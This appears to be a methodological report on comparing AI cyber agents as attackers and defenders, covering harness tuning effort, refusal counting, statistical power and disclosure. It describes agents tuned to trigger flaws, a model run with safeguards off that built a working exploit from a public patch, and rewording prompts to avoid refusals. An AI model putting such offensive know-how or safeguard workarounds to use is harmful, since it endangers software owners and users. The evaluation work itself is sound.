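Researchers have begun to use automated search to improve cyber agents, mostly at finding and triggering flaws. Ullah and colleagues' program improves the instructions, skill files and reference documents an agent reads, without changing the rest of the harness. They tested it on CyberGym, where an agent has to write an input that triggers a known flaw. With fewer than 200 training examples, the program raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 38% to 55% and GPT-5.4's from 49% to 67.5%.

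These gains are much larger than the 8.9 points that Chacko and colleagues found for written guidance on capture-the-flag challenges. The models and tasks differ, so both results can be right. But an evaluator can't assume that written guidance is useless for attackers just because one set of skill files added little.

Ullah and colleagues also describe AgentFlow, which searches for better ways to divide vulnerability discovery among several agents. It found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. Neither system has a matching result for defence, so automated search could widen the gap in effort between attackers and defenders unless evaluators also run it on defenders.

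Running SelfOp on both roles still wouldn't give them equal help, because it can learn from the developers' official repair of each flaw. That repair gives an attacker a hint about where the flaw is, but it gives a repair agent a correct answer. The evaluator would have to decide whether to hide the repairs from both roles or let each role learn from solved examples of its own job.

The model that runs the search also affects the result. GPT-5.4-mini reached 55% with skills it had written for itself and 65% with skills written by GPT-5.4. If a stronger model wrote the attacker's skills than wrote the defender's, giving both sides the same number of rounds wouldn't equalise the effort.

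### Counting refusals separately

The evaluator should record each run as a success, a failure or a refusal. Before the scored run, it should define a refusal, for example as a run in which the model declines the task and makes no further tool calls. It should also decide whether engineers may reword prompts to avoid refusals, and apply the same rule to both roles.

When an attacker refuses some runs, an evaluator can report the lowest and highest success rates it could have had without refusals, rather than guess how those runs would have gone. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 50% of its runs, fails in 25% and refuses in 25%. Its success rate without refusals would be 50% if it would have failed every refused run, and 75% if it would have succeeded in all of them. This range is little help when a model refuses almost every run. For GPT-5.6 Sol's first set of attack runs in the tests by Kassianik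 and colleagues, it would be 9.4% to 100%, and the evaluator could narrow it only by testing a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

SWE-Duel shows that the way an evaluator scores missing attempts can change a ranking considerably. In 281 of its 1,500 turns, a system failed to produce a valid task, so its opponent automatically got the point. When Minn and colleagues excluded these turns, Nemotron 3 Ultra rose from ninth place to third. Both rankings are correct, but the one that includes these turns also measures whether a system can produce a valid task. Similarly, a score that counts refusals as failures measures what a user would get from the model.

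### A worked example with 2,400 runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model shifts the balance towards attack. It tests two models in three harnesses: the shared baseline, one tuned for attack and one tuned for defence. Each model and harness plays both roles on the same 40 held-out flaws, with five repeats. That makes

2 models × 3 harnesses × 2 roles × 40 tasks × 5 repeats = 2,400 runs.

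At $10 per run, the scored runs cost $24,000. The invented results, in percent, are:

| Model | Role | Baseline | Attack-tuned | Defence-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Attack | 30 | 50 | 33 |
| Old | Defence | 40 | 42 | 55 |
| New | Attack | 45 | 60 | 47 |
| New | Defence | 48 | 50 | 60 |

For the old model, the harness gain is 50 − 30 = 20 points for attack and 55 − 40 = 15 points for defence. For the new model, the gain is 15 points for attack and 12 for defence.

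In the baseline harness, the role gap is +10 for the old model and +3 for the new one, a change of −7. When each role has its own tuned harness, the gap goes from +5 to 0, a change of −5. Both comparisons suggest that the new model is better at attack, relative to defence, than the old one.

The runs in which a role uses the other role's harness are a useful check on the tuning, though the evaluator could save $8,000 by leaving them out. Here the attack-tuned harness adds only two points to defence, so the engineering was specific to attack. If it had scored higher on defence than the defence-tuned harness, that would have shown that the defender had not reached its plateau.

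The evaluator should treat the 40 tasks, not the 2,400 runs, as the units of evidence when testing whether the change of −5 could be luck, because five attempts at one easy task give little evidence about other tasks. In an extreme case from SWE-Duel, nine of Nemotron's ten contested wins as a bug planter came from a single bug that it used against ten opponents.

For each task, the evaluator averages the five repeats and subtracts the old model's role gap from the new model's. The mean of these 40 differences is −5 points. If their standard deviation is 40 points, the standard error is 40/√40, or about 6.3, and the 95% interval runs from about −17 to +7. So $24,000 isn't enough to show that the new model favours attack more than the old one.

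An evaluator can use the same data to answer the easier question of whether the attack tuning worked. If the task-by-task differences behind the old model's 20-point attack gain have a standard deviation of 35 points, the interval for that gain is about 9 to 31 points, so the tuning clearly worked on this kind of task.

The evaluator can also estimate these intervals by repeating two steps thousands of times: draw 40 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result. Each draw must keep all 60 runs on a task together. If several flaws come from the same codebase, the evaluator should draw codebases instead of tasks.

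More tasks usually help more than extra repeats. Suppose that, without any luck between repeats, the standard deviation would be 30 points instead of 40. The options for measuring the change in the role gap are then:

| Design | Cost of scored runs | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 5 repeats | $24,000 | ±12.4 |
| 40 tasks, 10 repeats | $48,000 | ±11.0 |
| 80 tasks, 5 repeats | $48,000 | ±8.8 |
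| 200 tasks, 1 repeat | $24,000 | ±9.2 |

The last design may be more expensive than it looks, because building and checking 200 tasks that work in both roles could cost far more than the runs.

Ten dollars per run is a reasonable but uncertain guess. The main SWE-Duel tournament cost $2,109, or about $1.40 per turn, while threat hunting with Claude Opus 4.6 in Simbian's tests cost $17.98 per run. Tuning can also cost more than scoring. The minimum in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, ten rounds on 89 tasks with two attempts each, comes to 1,780 runs. At $10 per run, doing this for both roles would cost $35,600, excluding the cost of the agents that analyse the runs and edit the harness.

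### Does equal time buy equal progress?

Equal budgets can lead to unequal progress, as in the earlier example of one week's work on each role, and no budget rule can fix this. An evaluator who wants to compare plateaus should keep working on the slower role until it plateaus too. If the aim is to measure what a fixed amount of work achieves, the unequal progress is part of the result.

In both cases, the evaluator can save the harness after each round of tuning and later run each saved version on the final tasks. Plotting the results would show whether the defender was catching up when tuning stopped, but using them to choose the winning version would spoil the test. Even two or three saved versions per role would be better than only the final one.

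### What if one engineer is better?

Engineers differ in skill, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) notes that improving a harness still takes a lot of field-specific expertise. Suppose one engineer can add 20 points to any harness in a month and another can add 10. If the first works on the attacker and the second on the defender, the attacker gains a 10-point advantage even though both engineers work the same hours.

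The evaluator can reduce this problem by having each engineer tune both roles, starting from separate copies of the baseline. The average gain is then 15 points for each role. Half the engineers should start with attack and half with defence, because each engineer will bring lessons from the first role to the second.

This doesn't help if all the engineers have spent their careers breaking into systems. The evaluator then needs people with defensive experience, even if that means using two specialist teams whose general ability is harder to compare. Automated search avoids differences between people but may still favour the attacker, because a model that knows more about attack may write better attack harnesses.

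### Can a harness be tuned to beat one opponent?

In a live match, engineers can improve a harness by learning the habits of the opponent they practise against. This may partly explain why the CAGE 4 defenders did so badly against an unfamiliar attacker.

Some results in SWE-Duel may also depend on the opponent. Kimi K2.7 Code won 17.9% of its contested turns as a bug planter, but a fixed reviewer, GLM-5.2 in mini-swe-agent, solved all 13 of Kimi's tasks. Minn and colleagues suggest that Kimi's wins came against a few weaker reviewers. The evidence is limited, because with only 13 tasks the fixed reviewer's true failure rate could be as high as 22.8%.

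As with tasks, the evaluator can have engineers tune against several development opponents, then score matches against others they haven't seen. Each side should get the same number of practice matches against opponents of similar strength, so that neither is better trained.

At least one opponent should also stay fixed from one evaluation to the next. In SWE-Duel, the same DeepSeek reviewer failed on one of 25 tasks written by two older GLM models and on six of 14 written by GLM-5.3. The reviewer didn't change, so the newer model's tasks were probably harder. The evaluator still needs matches against live opponents, because a fixed opponent doesn't adapt.

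## What should a report disclose when effort is unequal?

Sometimes an evaluator can't equalise the effort. Tuning a second harness takes time and specialists, and even established evaluators have limited capacity. METR, for example, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a new model late or skip it. An evaluator can still publish attack and defence scores if it discloses how much work went into each.

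### Ten facts about each role

The table shows what a full disclosure might look like for an invented evaluation with 200 scored runs per role:

| Fact | Attacker agent | Defender agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and version | Custom, version 2.3 | Shared baseline, version 1.1 |
| Prompts | Full text | Full text |
| Tools | Command line, network scanner, code analyser | Command line |
| Engineering time and expertise | 3 weeks, two penetration testers | 1 day, the same two people |
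| Configurations tried | 24 | 2 |
| Development tasks used | 60 | 10 |
| Selection rule | Best score on the checking set | Best score on the checking set |
| Refusals | 6 of 200 runs | 31 of 200 runs |
| Model access | Safeguards off | Public version |
| Gain from the last change | +0.5 points | +6 points |

A report should disclose the harness version, prompts and tools so that another team can repeat the test. Later versions of CAI fixed the problem that hampered the attackers in Balassone and colleagues' study, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a harness had the fault. A tool list also helps readers interpret a gap, such as the 28-point gap Starace found between harnesses with different tools.

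Engineering time and the number of configurations show how much chance each role had to improve. The builders' expertise matters separately. In the invented example, penetration testers would still be building the defender even if it also got three weeks.

Readers can use the development tasks and the selection rule to judge whether a score is inflated. If the engineers had picked the best of 24 attack configurations based on scores from the final tasks, part of the attack score would be due to luck.

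A report should disclose refusals alongside which version of the model each side could access. Here the defender refused 31 runs, perhaps because the public version would not reproduce a flaw before repairing it. The attacker ran without safeguards, so the comparison is partly between two versions of the model.

The gain from each side's last change is the best sign of which way the result is biased. The attacker had almost stopped improving, while the defender's only revision added six points. That gain could be luck because the checking set was small, but given that the defender got only one day of work, it suggests the defender was well short of its plateau.

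### What evaluators report now

Few published evaluations disclose nearly this much. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to audit 18,574 papers that tested AI models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They searched the 4,766 papers available in full text for six settings: the prompting strategy, the reasoning mode, the amount of reasoning, the tools, the harness and any use of several agents. They could determine which settings applied in 3,052 papers, and only 36 of those (1.18%) reported every setting that applied.

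About 72% of papers reported the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any tools. The share of papers with complete reporting is rising slowly, from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

The audit has no separate category for cybersecurity, so the rate there could be higher or lower. Some of the omissions may also be harmless, because researchers who typed medical questions into a chat window may not have thought to mention that the model had no tools. But none of the six settings measures effort, so even if a paper reported them all, readers couldn't tell whether its harness took an afternoon or three months to build.

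METR is an exception. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models and did lighter elicitation for the rest, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Starace, Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Readers can therefore ask whether the extra work accounts for part of the two tuned models' scores. The paper's wording doesn't make clear whether the figure is a total or applies to each model, which could double the effort, so evaluators should specify which they mean.

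The final code of a harness may not show how much work went into it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that most models ran in METR's standard harness, which METR modified slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Even a slight modification can take weeks if engineers test and discard dozens of others first.

*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, discloses model access well but effort poorly. It states that the model ran without the cyber safeguards OpenAI uses in deployment, so the results don't measure the risk from the public version. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in FrontierCyber, a benchmark in which models attack real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular didn't test defence.

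Irregular gives the FrontierCyber success rates for the best harness but doesn't name the harnesses or say how many it tried. The number of harnesses matters because the best of several scores is partly luck. Irregular judges Sol slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 overall. If it tried more harnesses with one model than with the other, that alone could produce a small difference in their FrontierCyber rates.

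Irregular is much more precise about the targets. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* says Irregular ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot of the challenges, software versions, setups and scoring rules. The date matters because a flaw that is secret in June can be public by September, which makes the same challenge easier. The article also reports that Irregular spent six months building the benchmark. Reporting the time spent on the harnesses would take one more sentence.

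Seah and colleagues' report on the joint exercise has the opposite gap. It describes the changes to prompts and tools but identifies the models only by letters. This suits an exercise meant to improve testing methods rather than rate models, but readers can't compare the results with another test of the same model.

Balassone and colleagues disclose more about the two roles than most. They give the exact model version, each role's access, the full prompts for both agents and the cost of each team, and their harness is open source. The main omission is the engineering time spent on each role, so it is hard to say whether better attack engineering would erase the defenders' 26-point lead, although readers can still calculate how much better it would have to be.

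### What guidance asks for, and whether it covers defenders

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already recommends much of the list above. It asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why they chose the final settings. They should also state whether safeguards were on and describe any attempts to bypass them.

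The guidance suggests using two to five tasks for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a small cyber benchmark, this leaves too few tasks to measure the final score precisely. With 40 tasks, the final set would have 8 to 12, and a single pass through ten tasks with a 50% success rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, but an evaluator who departs from them should report the number of tasks in each set for the attacker and for the defender.

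The guidance doesn't mention defender agents, and evaluations of agents in general are outside its scope, although many of its practices apply to them. One of its principles would need changing before it could be used to compare attackers with defenders. Under that principle, prompts can differ between models, but evaluators should score all outputs by the same criteria. They can't do that when one agent has to break into a service and the other has to keep it running.

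For agents, it refers readers to several other documents, including a draft from NIST's US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI released the draft in January 2026 and opened it for comments until the end of March. The draft covers language models and agent systems, and one of its three sections is about analysing and reporting results. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, doesn't distinguish attackers from defenders.

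The AI Security Institute designed its elicitation protocol to find dangerous capabilities, which in cybersecurity are mostly offensive, but the same methods would work for a defender.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for reporting a model's version and settings. An evaluator comparing attack with defence could complete a checklist like this once for each role and add the effort figures. The Network leaves open which items an evaluator with few resources should prioritise. When effort differs between roles, the engineering time, the number of configurations and the gain from the last change are probably the most useful, because they show which side's elicitation fell short. They also take almost no effort to record during the work and are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

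### How much extra harness gain would reverse the result?

A tipping-point calculation gives how much better the losing side would have to do to tie. If that improvement is far larger than any harness is likely to provide, unequal effort probably didn't decide the result.

In the 23 matches run by Balassone and colleagues, defenders patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases, and attackers broke in in 13 of 46. Attackers would need 12 more successes, or 26.1 percentage points, to match defenders. Under the strictest definition of defence, which requires a patch, full availability and no intrusion, only seven defenders succeeded. Defenders would then need six more successes, or 13.0 percentage points, to match attackers.

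The table compares these amounts with harness effects from earlier experiments. The last column gives the extra successes as a share of the earlier failures, because a harness can't add many points to a score that is already high. For the measured effects, it is a net figure:

| Comparison | Rise, in points | Extra successes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed:** attack to match patching | 26.1 | 12 of 33 | 36% |
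| **Needed:** strictest defence to match attack | 13.0 | 6 of 39 | 15% |
| **Measured:** GPT-4o attacking, new InterCode harness | 41.2 | 35 of 42 | 83% |
| **Measured:** o3-high attacking, Codex instead of plain harness | 10.0 | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| **Measured:** o3-high repairing, Codex instead of plain harness | 55.0 | 22 of 26 | 85% |
| **Measured:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 attacking, most written guidance | 8.9 | 4 of 10 | 40% |

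Attack's lead under the strictest definition looks fragile. Defence needs only 13 points to close the gap, and one change of harness raised o3-high's repair score by 55 points. The lead for patching is harder to overturn. One new attack harness added more than the 26 points needed, but the harness it replaced showed the model only its last five actions. The other two attack gains are much smaller, and the one from written guidance may be due to chance.

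Run length affects this comparison too. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in five harnesses on 50 circuit-design tasks. Scores across the harnesses ranged from 56% to 72% after two hours, but only from 80% to 86% after six. Circuit design differs from hacking, but if attackers behave similarly, the choice of harness could matter more in a 15-minute match than in a long operation.

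The measured effects also need checking. Starace cites a 29-point gain for Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 33% to 62.2%, from Pimpale and colleagues. That gain would be just large enough to reverse the patching result. Gringras and Salahshoor use a harness effect on the same benchmark that cuts a score to 53% of its original value, but they note that the model also changes, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet. The ratio of Starace's two scores is also 53%. If these are the same results, some of the 29 points come from a newer model.

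Defence may also need fewer than six extra successes to match attack. The calculation assumes that attackers still get into 13 machines, but a better defender would keep some attackers out. In four cases, a defender patched a flaw and kept full availability, but an attacker got in anyway. If faster patching had stopped three of those attackers, defence would have risen from 7 to 10 and attack would have fallen from 13 to 10. When one side's success is the other side's failure, each changed result narrows the gap by two, so the tipping point is half as large.

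Two other cautions apply to any such calculation:

- **Both harnesses might improve.** If tuning would have added ten points to patching as well, attack would need 36 points rather than 26. The tipping point is the extra gain on one side beyond the gain on the other.
- **The gap is itself an estimate.** Treating the 46 attacks and 46 defences as independent, the 95% interval for the 26-point lead runs from about 7 to 45 points. At the low end, three or four more break-ins would be enough to erase it.

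The calculation also gives evaluators a reason to count how many attacks in the logs failed because CAI couldn't open a remote command line. The lead for patching would depend on that fault if it caused a dozen failures, but would look more solid if it caused only one or two. An evaluator with an extra week could learn even more by tuning the weaker harness and measuring the gain directly.

### What a report can claim

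The wording of a claim should match what the evaluator knows about the effort. These examples use the invented scores from the earlier comparison of tuned and untuned harnesses:

| Effort | A claim the scores support | A claim they don't support |
|---|---|---|
| Shared baseline | "In the same plain harness, the model scored 5 points higher on defence than on attack." | "The model is better at defence." |
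| Equal | "After two months of tuning for each role, attack led by 3 points." | "Attack leads however much work each side does." |
| Unequal | "A tuned attacker scored 20 points more than an untuned defender. Equally large gains from defensive tuning would close the gap." | "The model favours attack by 20 points." |
| Unknown | "This attacker scored 55% and this defender 35%. We don't know how much work went into either harness." | "Attack is easier than defence for AI." |

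The unsupported claim in the last row is the most tempting, because it seems to answer the question readers care about. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Balassone and colleagues open their abstract by asking whether "AI systems" are more effective at attacking or defending, but they tested one model in one harness. A narrower claim would be that, when only the defender had the password, Claude Sonnet 4 in CAI patched flaws more often than it broke in.

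If the neglected side wins, the evaluator can still draw a firm conclusion, but should say which side had less work.

### When disclosure could help attackers

Publishing everything about a strong attack harness could help criminals, because they can copy software and prompts with almost no effort. But the same details let other researchers check the result and let defenders practise against a realistic attack.

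Evaluators already face a version of this problem when their agents find flaws. Irregular reported the flaws to the people responsible for the affected products but did not publish technical details, because some systems may still be vulnerable. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol found a repair that developers had added to a program's public code 55 minutes before the test began. It identified the underlying flaw and had a working exploit within five hours of the repair appearing. The developers released the repaired version four days later.

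Delaying disclosure until users install a repair makes sense for a single flaw, but it works less well for a harness, which can find other flaws after users fix the first. The delay helps only until attackers have something equally good.

Most of the ten facts are safe to publish. A criminal gains little from learning that an attacker agent took three weeks and 24 configurations, or that it refused six runs. The risk comes mainly from the prompts, custom tools and code. An evaluator can withhold those and still publish the summary effort figures, which readers need to judge the direction of the bias.

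Readers would have to take those figures on trust, though. A company that sells defensive software could exaggerate the work it put into a competitor's harness, and an honest team could forget a week of early experiments. A trusted reviewer could inspect the harnesses and work logs in private, rerun a sample of tasks and publish a short statement of what they confirmed. The reviewer would need to be independent of the evaluator and have enough experience of both attack and defence to recognise a neglected harness. A published fingerprint of each harness would let the reviewer check that they have the version that produced the scores.

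A report could also publish the defender's harness and withhold the attacker's, since defenders can use the code immediately. But a repair harness that reproduces flaws before fixing them contains some attack tools too, and attackers could study the published defender to find what it misses. Outsiders could check only the defender's side of the comparison.

The most useful compromise is probably to publish the shared baseline harness in full, along with both roles' scores using it. Anyone could then repeat the baseline comparison, and readers would have to trust the evaluator only about the harness gains. In the invented example, outsiders could check the 5-point lead for defence but would have to trust the reviewer about the attacker's 25-point gain.
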